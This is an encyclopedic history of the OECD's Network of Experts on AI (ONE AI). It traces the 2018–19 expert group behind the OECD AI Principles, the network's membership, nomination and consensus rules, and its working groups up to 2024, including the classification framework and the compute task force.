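# The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI): its history from founding to restructuring

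## The expert group behind the OECD AI Principles, 2018 to 2019

The OECD Network of Experts on AI, or ONE AI, is an informal network of volunteer specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on artificial intelligence. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of market democracies based in Paris. The network's participants come from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and technical bodies. They make no decisions and issue no guidance in the OECD's name, under the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024). The OECD's digital policy committee agreed to create the network in July 2019, and it first met in early 2020. The OECD was to merge it with the expert group of the Global Partnership on AI from July 2024.

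ONE AI had no powers, but governments have used a good deal of its advice. It grew out of a temporary group of experts whose proposal formed the basis of the OECD AI Principles, the non-binding Recommendation on AI that the OECD's members adopted in May 2019. The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has since been widely used. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a study of where such definitions come from, found that most standards and regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's frameworks. Much AI regulation therefore got its vocabulary from the work of these groups, so it matters who sat in them, who chose them and who could overrule them.

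The temporary group went by the acronym AIGO, for AI Group of experts at the OECD. (An official working party of government delegates has used the same acronym since 2022; it is a different body.)

### How the OECD makes a recommendation

The OECD's highest decision-making body is the Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission sit. Below it are committees of government delegates, each covering its own field. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), which became the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, handled digital matters. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, organises the meetings and writes most of the papers, which the committee declassifies, or formally approves for publication. Four stakeholder groups represent outside interests in the committee: BIAC for business, TUAC for trade unions, CSISAC for civil society and ITAC for the internet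 technical community. A committee proposes a Recommendation, which takes effect when the Council adopts it but is not legally binding. Karine Perset of the Secretariat called the Recommendation on AI "a strong political commitment" to use the principles as a common framework for national policy, according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

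### From Takamatsu to the decision of May 2018

The push for AI principles came from Japan. When the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu in April 2016, the Japanese minister presented draft principles for AI development, as Japan's Cabinet Office (2018) recounts in *国際的な議論等諸外国の動向*. The draft had eight headings: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Japan then encouraged the OECD to do analysis and hold events on the subject. The OECD held a foresight forum on AI later that year, and on 26 and 27 October 2017 it ran the conference *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies* in Paris with Japan's communications ministry.

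About 300 people attended. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2017), in *国際的な議論及び海外の議論の動向*, the ten sessions covered topics including machine learning research, satellite data, jobs, privacy and liability. The speakers disagreed widely on oversight. Some were content to keep talking, while others favoured soft law or government regulation. But they shared a sense that the OECD was the place to continue the discussion. CSISAC (2017) noted with approval that the chair had identified the OECD as the right forum for a policy framework.

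CDEP discussed the matter less than a month later, on 21 and 22 November. Twelve delegations backed a plan to start work towards a Recommendation in 2019 or later. Britain and Canada suggested limiting its scope to transparency, trustworthiness and ethics. The Netherlands wanted it to cover data access and data sharing as well (the adopted text does encourage data sharing, through mechanisms such as data trusts). Japan insisted that a Recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that would make AI developers hold back. The delegations agreed only on a direction, and drafting a Recommendation still needed separate approval.

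Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2018) reports in *国内外の動向及び国際的な議論の動向* that CDEP, at its meeting on 16–18 May 2018, agreed to work towards a Recommendation, to form an expert group to work out its principles, and to set up an AI policy observatory. Eighteen delegations, including Egypt and Argentina, spoke in favour, as did the business and union advisory bodies.

### Who sat on the group

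Government delegations and the stakeholder groups nominated most of the members, and the Secretariat invited others. The list of participants that the OECD published has 55 members:

| Delegation or group | Members |
|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

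Another nine people contributed without being members, and eight more helped the subgroups, among them the chair of the international standards committee on AI.

Governments and the European Commission thus filled 33 of the 55 seats. Six of the 31 national members worked at universities or research institutes, but an academic post did not make a member independent of the government that had nominated them. Susumu Hirano and Osamu Sudoh, the two Japanese professors, came to share proposals from their Cabinet Office and communications ministry, and Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019) describes them as acting "on behalf of Japan". The word "expert" in the group's name is best read as referring to members' qualifications rather than their neutrality.

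Five of the 13 invited experts came from AI laboratories and technology companies, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. They joined four business nominees, two of them from IBM and Microsoft, which brought industry's total to nine, compared with two for the unions. Of the other invited experts, five came from universities or public research (Harvard, MIT and the French institute INRIA), two from civil society organisations and one from UNESCO.

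The list looks thinnest in its geographic coverage. Twenty of the 23 countries were OECD members, so 16 of the 36 members at the time had no national nominee. The other three countries, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, did not sign up to the Principles in May 2019. Six other non-members did, but none of them had anyone on the group. Mexico was the only Latin American country with a seat, and no African country had one, although Egypt had supported the plan in CDEP.

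Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and CDEP, the committee that would receive the experts' proposal.

### Four meetings in five months

The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, with a draft already prepared under the title "Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI". One member, Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, wrote reports for his colleagues at home that provide a rare inside account. *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica* (2018) describes a draft in three layers: general principles, principles for the design, development and operation of AI, and principles for public policy. The members went through it item by item. Juárez Mojica pressed for language on job displacement, on the concentration of AI's benefits in a few hands, and on retraining. He also argued that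 unless the text settled who could inspect an algorithm and under what conditions, audits might conflict with intellectual property and hold back innovation. He reported that other members echoed most of his points and agreed to send written comments before the next session.

The second meeting was also in Paris, in November 2018. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a civil society text, had appeared in October. In *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CSISAC announced a plan to propose them as a reference for the OECD's work. Marc Rotenberg, who represented CSISAC in the expert group, urged OECD countries that November to endorse them. According to EPIC (2018), the privacy organisation he led, more than 200 experts and 50 NGOs supported the guidelines. The preamble of the adopted Recommendation does not name them and refers only generally to work in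 other "governmental and non-governmental fora".

The group held its third meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, back to back with a policy congress there. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* gives the dates as 15–17 January. The fourth and last meeting took place in Dubai on 8 and 9 February, alongside the World Government Summit, and lasted a day and a half. The members again reviewed the whole text and its structure, and approved it "en lo general" (in general terms), as Juárez Mojica (2019) put it in a second *Informe*.

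### The definition and the lifecycle

Meanwhile, two subgroups had worked on technical questions. Juárez Mojica and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA moderated the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle.

The first subgroup wanted a definition that was technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. The version that the Council adopted describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards human-defined objectives by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It adds that systems differ in how much autonomy they have. The definition names no technique, so a hand-written set of rules for approving loans can meet it as easily as a neural network can, and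 a change of method does not by itself make the wording obsolete. On 8 November 2023, the Council revised the parts on objectives and outputs to allow for implicit objectives and, as the OECD explained, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, which produces "content".

The AI system lifecycle has four phases. The first, "design, data and models", covers planning, collecting and processing data, and building the model. The second is verification and validation, the third is deployment, and the fourth is operation and monitoring, during which the operator may decide to retire the system. The phases often repeat and need not happen in order.

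The AI system lifecycle helps assign duties under the Principles to actors according to their roles. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in the lifecycle, and "stakeholders" as everyone involved in or affected by AI systems. Suppose one company trains a model for screening job applicants and an employer buys it. The company is an actor in the first phase of the lifecycle and can answer for the training data. The employer is an actor in the last two phases and can answer for how its managers use the scores and whether anyone checks them. The applicant is a stakeholder without these duties, but should be able to understand and challenge the outcome.

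Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, a member of the group, told the forum in Berlin that the process was unusual because it acknowledged that responsibilities extend beyond the "tech provider" to those who deploy, operate and maintain AI. Providers have reason to welcome that view, and it is correct as far as it goes, since a developer cannot monitor a system that runs on a customer's premises. However, the Recommendation does not assign particular duties to particular actors. It uses phrases such as "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act", so whoever applies the text must decide how to divide them. It also defines an AI system but not an AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* finds that the unclear boundary between the two now makes it hard in practice to work out who has which responsibilities, and that later changes to the OECD's frameworks made the ambiguity worse.

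### From proposal to Recommendation

The experts made a proposal for the OECD AI Principles but did not write the version that governments adopted. Their part ended in Dubai. On 28 February, Japan's Cabinet Office (2019) set out the remaining steps in *国内外の動向*: the Secretariat would draft a Recommendation from the experts' results, CDEP would discuss it at a special meeting in March, and it would go to the ministers in May. CDEP met on 14 and 15 March, less than five weeks after Dubai, approved a final draft and sent it to the Council. The Council adopted it on 22 May 2019.

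The experts and negotiators were not entirely separate groups. Min chaired both bodies, and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum was an invited expert on the group. According to her organisation's notice, *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019), the Forum represented civil society in CDEP as the committee reviewed the experts' text.

The adopted Recommendation kept the structure of the experts' proposal. According to the Japanese account, the experts left Dubai with principles for the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI and a separate set of points on national policies and international co-operation, where in September there had been three layers. The Recommendation has the same two sections. It also opens with the terms for AI systems and their lifecycle, which *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (OECD, 2019), the record of the group's deliberations, presents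 as the group's main products. The evidence is weaker for the individual principles. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (OECD, 2019) credits the group's work for a list of priorities very close to the final five principles, but the book came out in June, when the OECD already had the adopted wording. The OECD has described the group's contribution in terms ranging from "informed", in the scoping paper's abstract, to "formed the basis", in a 2020 meeting document, and the stronger phrase seems fair for the structure.

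The adopted text has five principles. The first four are that AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect human-centred values and fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe. The fifth is that AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on research investment, a digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. Several of Japan's eight headings from 2016 are recognisable in the text, but controllability and user assistance no longer have their own headings.

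All 36 OECD members signed up to the Principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June the leaders of the G20, which includes large non-members of the OECD such as China and India, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles at their summit in Osaka. When Perset described these in Berlin as "similar" to the OECD's, the session's moderator, Yoichi Iida, who had led the G20 talks, corrected her, saying they were identical.

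### What the unions asked for, and who was missing

After the first meeting, TUAC complained that too many policy proposals on AI's effects on society "start and end with education and training", often leaving out collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, TUAC called for humans to stay in command of AI systems and have a right to an explanation. It wanted governments to devise and fund transition strategies for workers whose tasks change, and unions to have a part in innovation policy and training. It also called for audits for bias and security risks, a discussion of liability, and compulsory simulation and validation when developers test AI.

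Much of this has a counterpart in the Recommendation, which includes labour rights among the values that AI actors should respect. People adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome, and governments should ensure a fair transition for workers "including through social dialogue", with training throughout their working lives and support for those who lose their jobs. The unions did rather well on substance with two of the 55 seats, though others, including Juárez Mojica, had asked for similar things.

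They had less success in securing the means to achieve their aims. The labour clauses do not mention collective bargaining or funding for the transition. Human command was weakened to a "capacity for human determination", which the text gives as one example of a safeguard, to be used only where it suits the context. The text includes validation as a phase of the lifecycle but could not make it compulsory, because the text is non-binding.

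TUAC at least had members in the expert group. In Berlin in November 2019, six months after the principles were adopted, Perset showed a map of the countries that the OECD and G20 principles now covered. She said it also showed the need to reach out to regions such as Africa, "which have not been closely involved in the process yet".

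## The founding of ONE AI: members, nominations and reporting

By May 2019 governments had agreed on what trustworthy AI should look like, but they had little guidance on how to achieve it. Adam Murray, the US diplomat who became ONE AI's first chair, wrote in an article for the OECD that adopting the Recommendation had been, in a sense, "the easy part". CDEP turned to the follow-on work within six weeks, at a meeting in Paris on 1 and 2 July, where delegates discussed a document on implementation and the plans for an AI policy observatory. People from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Netflix and the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) attended. USCIB reported "no concrete outputs" from the meeting and expected the Secretariat to bring revised papers back in November.

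The OECD nevertheless dates the decision to create the network to that month. In the network's terms of reference, the OECD explains that the AIGO expert group had been a success and that CDEP wanted a similar body to help deliver its programme of work on AI. The new task also suited a standing body better, because advice on putting principles into practice goes out of date quickly and has no obvious end point, whereas AIGO had a single proposal to write and could then disband. CDEP has had to renew the network's mandate each year, and by July 2024 it had done so every time.

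ONE AI's job was to supply policy, technical and business expertise for the OECD's analysis and recommendations, above all on good practices for implementing the Principles. It was part of the second phase of Going Digital, the OECD's project on the digital transformation of economies and societies.

### The first meeting

The network met at the OECD's headquarters on 26 and 27 February 2020. Murray opened with a discussion of the year's priorities and working methods, and the members then had lunch with a group of parliamentarians interested in AI. Cédric O, France's digital minister, spoke about his country's priorities for international co-operation. The organisers asked the experts which issues lawmakers should take up and which, if any, they should leave alone.

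The afternoon covered how organisations were already trying to make AI trustworthy. Lynne Parker of the White House discussed the right mix of policies, and Eric Badique of the European Commission presented its new White Paper on AI. The members then split into three sessions (OECD, 2020). One covered codes of conduct and included Singapore's model framework for companies, Facebook's initiatives and the Universal Guidelines, which Marc Rotenberg presented again. In another, on technical methods and standards, Jack Clark explained how OpenAI had handled GPT-2, a language model released in stages in 2019, and how it used model cards, short documents describing a model's intended uses and limits. In the session on government approaches, members heard from the chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, and from Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer at Leuven, on who controls AI in the workplace.

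On the second day the experts discussed how to classify AI systems. The AIGO expert group had defined an AI system, but statisticians needed a way to sort and count them. Kuansan Wang of Microsoft described an algorithm that groups types of AI automatically, using the company's database of academic research. Kathleen Walch of the analyst firm Cognilytica proposed seven patterns based on what applications do. The two approaches can group products differently, since a chatbot and a translation tool may share a technique but serve different purposes. The network hoped to reach broad agreement by late 2020 on how to measure AI consistently across fields.

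### The AI Policy Observatory

The experts stayed for the launch of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory later that day. Audrey Plonk, who had joined the OECD from Intel the year before to head its digital economy work, explained the observatory's purpose in a VentureBeat interview, *OECD on AI Policy Observatory launch*. She said the OECD could have put the Principles "on the shelf" and walked away, but wanted to give people data they could use. For example, she said, a small country writing its first AI strategy could look up what similar countries had done.

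The platform had four pillars, which the OECD set out in a brochure:

| Pillar | Contents |
|---|---|
| AI Principles | The Principles and practical guidance on applying them |
| Policy areas | OECD work on AI in fields such as jobs, skills, health and transport |
| Trends and data | Measurements from the OECD and its partners |
| Countries and initiatives | National AI policies, in a database built with the European Commission |

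ONE AI was to provide expert input to all four pillars and help the OECD exchange information with other international initiatives. The first pillar depended on the network most directly, because the practical guidance did not yet exist. The third also relied on companies, with LinkedIn supplying data on job skills and its owner, Microsoft, data on research. Microsoft also had two members in the network, so it was both advising the OECD and providing some of the evidence.

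The speakers at the launch were enthusiastic. Michael Sellitto of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said that AI initiatives had proliferated and that the OECD could become their "centre of gravity". Ulrik Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, promised that the platform was "not OECD-centred" and would reach out to the rest of the world, according to the OECD's report of the event. A hopeful report from the University of California, Berkeley, also used the Observatory as one of its three case studies and suggested that an international hub might help avert a race to the bottom in AI, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020).

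### The first members

Murray put the 2020 membership at over 70. It included representatives of 30 countries and the European Commission, nominees of the four stakeholder groups, and people from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The Secretariat invited others to fill gaps in expertise and representation.

The OECD's book of biographies for the first meeting profiles 62 members. Many of the national members were officials working on their country's AI strategy, such as Christine Hafskjold of Norway and Karla Cavalcanti of Brazil. Brazil had not been in the AIGO expert group, so Cavalcanti's seat slightly widened the geographic coverage. At least a dozen members worked for technology companies or AI laboratories, including IBM, Intel, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI, and two worked for trade union bodies.

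Most of the non-governmental nominees from the AIGO expert group joined ONE AI, including both from the unions (Anna Byhovskaya and Christina Colclough), both from civil society and three of the four from business. The technical community's representative changed, but the new one, Clara Neppel, came from the same engineering association, the IEEE. These members knew the Principles and the arguments behind them, which must have saved time. Much of the non-governmental advice on carrying out the Principles therefore came from people who had helped to propose them.

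The network soon grew to 88 members, according to *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI's announcement that its president had joined.

### The line to the committee

ONE AI reported to CDEP. The network's subgroups were to propose reports to the committee by the end of 2020, and the committee would decide what to do with them. This arrangement lasted until early 2022, when CDEP placed a new working party, AIGO, between itself and the experts.

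The chairs of ONE AI and CDEP each belonged to both bodies. Murray, who chaired ONE AI, worked on international communications policy at the State Department and was a US delegate to CDEP. He wrote that the chair of ONE AI had to be a government official from the committee "to facilitate close coordination". Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, whom CDEP elected as its chair in November 2019, was a member of ONE AI. In 2018 Wonki Min had chaired both the experts and the committee.

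A chair who sits in the committee can warn the experts, before they spend months on a proposal, that governments will not accept it. This arrangement also gave governments influence over the advice while the experts were still working on it, and made it less likely that ONE AI would send CDEP something unwelcome.

### How an expert gets a seat

The terms of reference that the OECD published on 17 July 2024 give the fullest account of the network's rules. They describe the network after four years of growth, when it had several expert groups, so some of the rules may not have applied in 2020.

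An OECD member country may nominate up to two members to each expert group and may in some cases add observers. Each of the four stakeholder groups may also appoint two members, and any further experts count as observers. Members and observers have practically the same standing, except that members get priority when a meeting room is too small for everyone.

If Norway's delegate to the digital policy committee wants a specialist from the country's data protection authority to join the expert group on AI incidents, the delegate emails the Secretariat with the specialist's qualifications and experience. The Secretariat passes these on to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite her. If they do, she has a seat for a year. If she leaves the authority for a bank during that time, she must tell both the Secretariat and the Norwegian delegation, which then agree to keep her or find a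 replacement. At the end of the year, she says whether she wants to continue. The co-chairs consider her attendance, her contributions and the expertise the group now needs, and Norway may recommend keeping her or nominate someone else.

Some experts join by invitation, without a nomination from a government or stakeholder group. Muller joined the incidents group this way in June 2023, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023). The Secretariat can invite experts, with the co-chairs' approval, when it thinks a group lacks certain knowledge or a point of view.

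The Secretariat selects each group's co-chairs in consultation with member countries and relevant experts. Each group should have at least two, with a balance between government, the private sector and civil society. A year before the terms appeared, the incidents group was far from that balance. Three of its four co-chairs worked for the European Commission or the US government, and the fourth was Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute.

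### Working rules

The OECD does not pay the experts and normally does not cover their travel. The groups meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the OECD estimates the minimum commitment at roughly two and a half hours a month. Co-chairs should expect to spend three to five hours.

Participants may not disclose a group's discussions or documents, or use them for any purpose outside the group's work. The Secretariat records the meetings and may publish a summary that does not attribute views to individuals. Confidentiality lets civil servants share tentative ideas without committing their ministries, but it is awkward for people who speak for a large membership. A union nominee who wanted to ask affiliated unions about a draft would first need permission. Anyone who wanted to write home in as much detail as Juárez Mojica had would probably need it too.

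The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly light. Experts must avoid conflicts and the appearance of them, and should exercise their judgement regardless of the interests of whoever appointed them. If a conflict arises, the expert may withdraw from the discussion or send a substitute, and the Secretariat and co-chairs handle each case individually. The terms do not require experts to declare their interests in advance. The delegation that appointed an expert can also recommend replacing her at the end of the year, even though she should set its interests aside.

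Groups aim for "full consensus", which means that nobody speaks against a report or recommendation at the last meetings or through official channels. If they can't reach it, they may settle for "rough consensus", in which a minority disagrees but a broad majority agrees. The terms set the minimum at half of the participants plus one, so in a group of 40, 21 people could approve a text over the objections of 19. Observers count as participants, so a country or stakeholder group that sends more of them would have more weight if a disagreement were decided by numbers.

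When a group cannot reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report if it describes the disagreement neutrally.

### Who decides

The OECD calls ONE AI "multi-stakeholder", a term that accurately describes who attends but is much less accurate about who holds authority. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a study of civil society's part in making AI rules, cites a definition by the scholars Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis. They define multistakeholder governance as at least two classes of actor working together on a public issue and sharing authority under procedural rules. ONE AI easily meets the first condition but fails the second, because the experts advise, the Secretariat writes the reports and government delegates approve them.

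The Secretariat influences the group's output by drafting the agendas, summaries and final reports, and it presents the reports to the official bodies. The terms require that a report "accurately reflect the deliberations and choices" of the group, and members who attended the meetings can object if it does not. But the Secretariat must still decide what to emphasise when it condenses a year of 90-minute calls into a single text, and volunteers with a few hours a month would struggle to contest every choice.

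The various interests did not share the leading roles equally at the start. Eight people moderated the first three working groups in 2020. Two were government officials, three came from Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and three from universities or research institutes. None came from a trade union or a civil society organisation.

The closest published criticism is of work on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Ki and colleagues interviewed six people from civil society organisations that had taken part in either process. They found that technical discussions, a shortage of money and the influence of business made it hard for such organisations to be heard, even where they had a formal right to take part. The sample is small, and ONE AI differs from these two negotiations over binding law. Its online meetings remove most of the cost of travel, and it reserves places for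 unions and civil society. However, the work is unpaid, and Microsoft can absorb those hours more easily than a small charity can.

OECD Watch, a civil society network, spent two years with union partners pressing the OECD for strong guidance on how companies should check for harms from AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the final text useful but disappointing because it does not identify many of the human and environmental risks. The complaint does not concern ONE AI, but it shows that being consulted does not guarantee a group the outcome it wants.

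However, the OECD can point to several safeguards. Co-chairs should tell the Secretariat if a stakeholder group is underrepresented, and the Secretariat should make "special efforts" to bring in missing interests. A group may also hold a public consultation, but does not have to. These measures can improve the range of advice that reaches governments, but the people giving that advice have no say in the decision.

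*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for international co-ordination on AI policy, praised the Observatory's flexibility and the established institutions behind it. It also argued that if the OECD wanted to be the undisputed centre of global AI policy, it would have to find a way to officially represent the whole international community. Four years later, a member country could nominate two experts to any group, while a partner country needed an invitation from the co-chairs and the Secretariat.

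## The working groups from 2020 to 2024

ONE AI did most of its work in smaller groups. It formed three of them at its first meeting in February 2020, the OECD reported that year. One was to develop a simple way to classify AI systems. A second, with 58 members, was to collect good practices for applying the five values-based principles, and the third was to do the same for the five recommendations to governments. Six of the eight co-moderators, including Marko Grobelnik, Jack Clark and Carolyn Nguyen, had served on the AIGO expert group.

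The groups often changed their names and tasks, and by mid-2024 there had been at least nine:

| Group | Dates | Co-chairs | Main output | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, later Classification & Risk | 2020–2022 | Grobelnik, Murdick, Clark, Hallensleben | Classification framework (February 2022) | Incidents; probably also Risk & Accountability |
| Trustworthy AI, later Tools & Accountability | 2020–2022 | Murray, Nguyen, O'Brien (in 2020) | *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) | Probably Risk & Accountability |
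| National policies | February 2020–March 2022 | Hlács, Sellitto | Report on implementing the Principles (June 2021) | AIGO working party |
| Compute task force, later Compute & Climate | From late 2020 | Strier, Clark, Heath (in 2023) | Compute blueprint (2023) | None by July 2024 |
| Risk & Accountability | From 2022 | Boujemaa, Hallensleben, Renda | Probably *Common Guideposts* (2023) | None by July 2024 |
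| Incidents | From January 2023 | Grobelnik, Orssich, Tabassi, Latonero | Definitions (May 2024) | None by July 2024 |
| AI Futures, probably once "AI foresight" | From July 2023 | Russell, Rossi, Schönstein | Report on future risks and benefits (November 2024) | None by July 2024 |
| Data and privacy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably *AI, Data Governance and Privacy* (June 2024) | None by July 2024 |
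| AI index | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Index, after July 2024 | None by July 2024 |

"Probably" marks a link inferred from similar names, tasks or people, without a clear statement from the OECD. The whole network grew from 88 experts to an estimated 200 or more by 2021, but the 2021 figure is hard to confirm, and some people, including Clark, sat on more than one group.

### How the classification framework came about

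The classification group's job was to give officials a way to tell different kinds of AI systems apart. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers virtual assistants, self-driving cars and algorithms that recommend videos to children, but these pose very different risks.

The OECD (2022) says that over 60 experts took part, and its membership list has 75 names. Of these, 31 came from national governments, including eight from the United States and five from Japan. Another six came from the European Commission and twelve from business. Nobody on the list came from a trade union, although one of the group's criteria was whether a system could take over tasks that people do.

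The experts met once in person and then online. They heard from outside speakers on subjects such as product safety and a database of AI incidents, and a small steering group continued the work between meetings. Perset led the drafting for the Secretariat, but the co-chairs and several other members researched and wrote key sections. These members therefore had more control over the text than the network's terms of reference suggest.

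In June 2021 the group held a public consultation and invited people to test the draft by classifying real systems in an online survey. It received more than 850 surveys, but only 151 were complete. Another 18 people fully classified a system of their own choice. Governments, including those of Australia, Brazil and Canada, sent written comments, as did insurers, software companies and privacy organisations.

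The OECD then checked how often people gave the same answer about the same system. Agreement averaged 85% on whether personal data could identify someone, but only 52% on whether the data were good enough for the purpose. The OECD concluded that respondents were "significantly better" at classifying a system's social and economic context than its technical features, but the published figures average about 70% for the context and 65% for the technical features, a difference of only about five percentage points. Some questions had only two possible answers, so agreement could not fall below 50%. Just seven people completed the survey for a system that finds icebergs in satellite images.

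The group kept the criteria that had confused people, including the one on displacing workers, but marked them for use only where "objective and consistent information is available". CDEP approved the report by written procedure on 13 January 2022, and the OECD published it in February, two years after the group's first meeting.

### Classifying a credit-scoring system

The framework has five dimensions. The experts' own example of a system that helps a bank decide whom to lend to shows how they work:

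| Dimension | What it covers | Credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, people affected, rights and well-being | Bank staff use it; applicants cannot opt out; it may affect equality and property rights |
| Economic Context | Sector, purpose and scale | Finance, for profit, in broad use; a failure would affect essential services |
| Data & Input | Where the data come from and what kind they are | Identified personal data, payment histories and rules written by experts |
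| AI Model | How developers build the model and how it works | A proprietary mix of rules and statistics |
| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently | Forecasting, with low autonomy |

The experts also classified AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. They rated its autonomy as high but found no effect on anyone's rights. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, and a regulator comparing the two systems would do better to start with who is affected and whether they can refuse. (The credit-scoring example has at least one odd entry. It puts the system under "human language technologies", though it works mainly with payment records.)

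The framework leaves out whatever a company does to reduce the risks, so it can be used to describe a system but not to judge how dangerous the system is in practice. It also works best for specific applications. To classify GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, the experts had to pick a single use, creative writing, and they acknowledged that an application giving medical advice would need different treatment. This second limit has mattered more as general-purpose models have spread.

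The experts also changed the definition of an AI system. They left "decisions" out of the list of outputs because, in their view, only humans make actual decisions. Governments did not adopt this change, and the revised definition of 2023 still includes decisions. According to the OECD, CDEP approved that definition in October 2023 in a joint session with its working party on AI.

When the report came out, Britain's medicines regulator and health technology assessment programme were already adapting the framework to classify new medical technologies.

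### Guidance for companies and governments

The group on trustworthy AI produced *Tools for Trustworthy AI* in 2021, which the AI Standards Hub lists as a framework for comparing implementation tools. Such tools range from software that tests for bias to codes of conduct. The OECD later worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build an online catalogue of them.

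On 22 June 2021, the national policies group published its main report on how countries were carrying out the five recommendations to governments. VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* describes the group as leaders of national AI strategies who shared policies worth copying and mistakes to avoid. The group also had other members, including Catelijne Muller of ALLAI.

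### The compute task force and its NVIDIA co-chair

The OECD proposed a fourth group in October 2020 to study "compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. According to the OECD's concept note, *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), policymakers had paid a lot of attention to data and algorithms but comparatively little to hardware. Perset told VentureBeat that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments".

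The concept note named one candidate for co-chair, Keith Strier, a vice president at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who had "indicated interest" in the role. In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier set out three questions for governments: how much AI compute their country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's plans.

These questions are hard to answer. If a Portuguese university rents processors from an American company's data centre in Ireland, any of the three countries could reasonably count them as its own. Even a simple count of machines can mislead. In November 2022 China had 162 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 127, but the American machines provided 44% of the list's total performance and the Chinese ones 11%.

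Strier brought relevant expertise from the consultancy EY, where he had advised dozens of governments, and a few companies held much of the knowledge and data that the group needed. But his job at NVIDIA also gave him a clear commercial interest. He was responsible for its commercial business with foreign governments, according to the OECD's speaker profile *Keith Strier*, so he was in effect helping to advise his own customers on how to work out how much compute they needed. A government that decided it had too little would probably buy more, and NVIDIA would be an obvious supplier.

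The task force also had a government co-chair. Sana Khareghani, the head of Britain's Office for AI, was the first, followed by Jennifer Tyldesley and then Tamsin Heath, both from the British digital ministry. Satoshi Matsuoka, who ran a Japanese public supercomputing centre, was also a co-chair for a time. By early 2023 the three co-chairs were Strier, Heath and Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, an AI company that needs a great deal of compute. A newly arrived official could challenge Strier, but Strier had been there from the start and knew the subject better.

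Their main report, the OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not read as promotional. It advises governments to assess their needs before they plan, and to consider skills, energy use and the risks of relying on a few suppliers. Its warning about "compute divides" between countries serves the interests of a company that sells processors, but the concern is reasonable. The stronger objection is to the appointment itself. Under the network's rules, experts should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and it is difficult to see how this appointment avoided it.

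The blueprint fell short of the original aim. In early 2021 the task force had hoped to have a framework by that autumn and then start gathering data, perhaps for a single measure of each country's compute. According to the blueprint, which CDEP approved on 23 December 2022, no country yet had enough data on its own capacity. The task force had at first planned to leave out public cloud services. The OECD later began to count the major providers' cloud computing hubs, according to its *AI Compute*.

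### The AIGO working party

In early 2022 CDEP turned the national policies group into the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which, unlike ONE AI's groups, had official status. Member governments nominate its delegates, who are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. Its job is to oversee and direct the committee's work on AI, including measurement, foresight, studies of national policies and outreach to countries outside the OECD.

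The remaining expert groups now had to send their work through the working party:

- **Before 2022:** ONE AI working groups → CDEP
- **From early 2022:** ONE AI expert groups → AIGO working party → CDEP

The change made sense because CDEP covered all of digital policy, while the working party's delegates dealt with AI every day and could examine drafts properly. They could also take useful ideas straight back to the ministries that would have to apply them.

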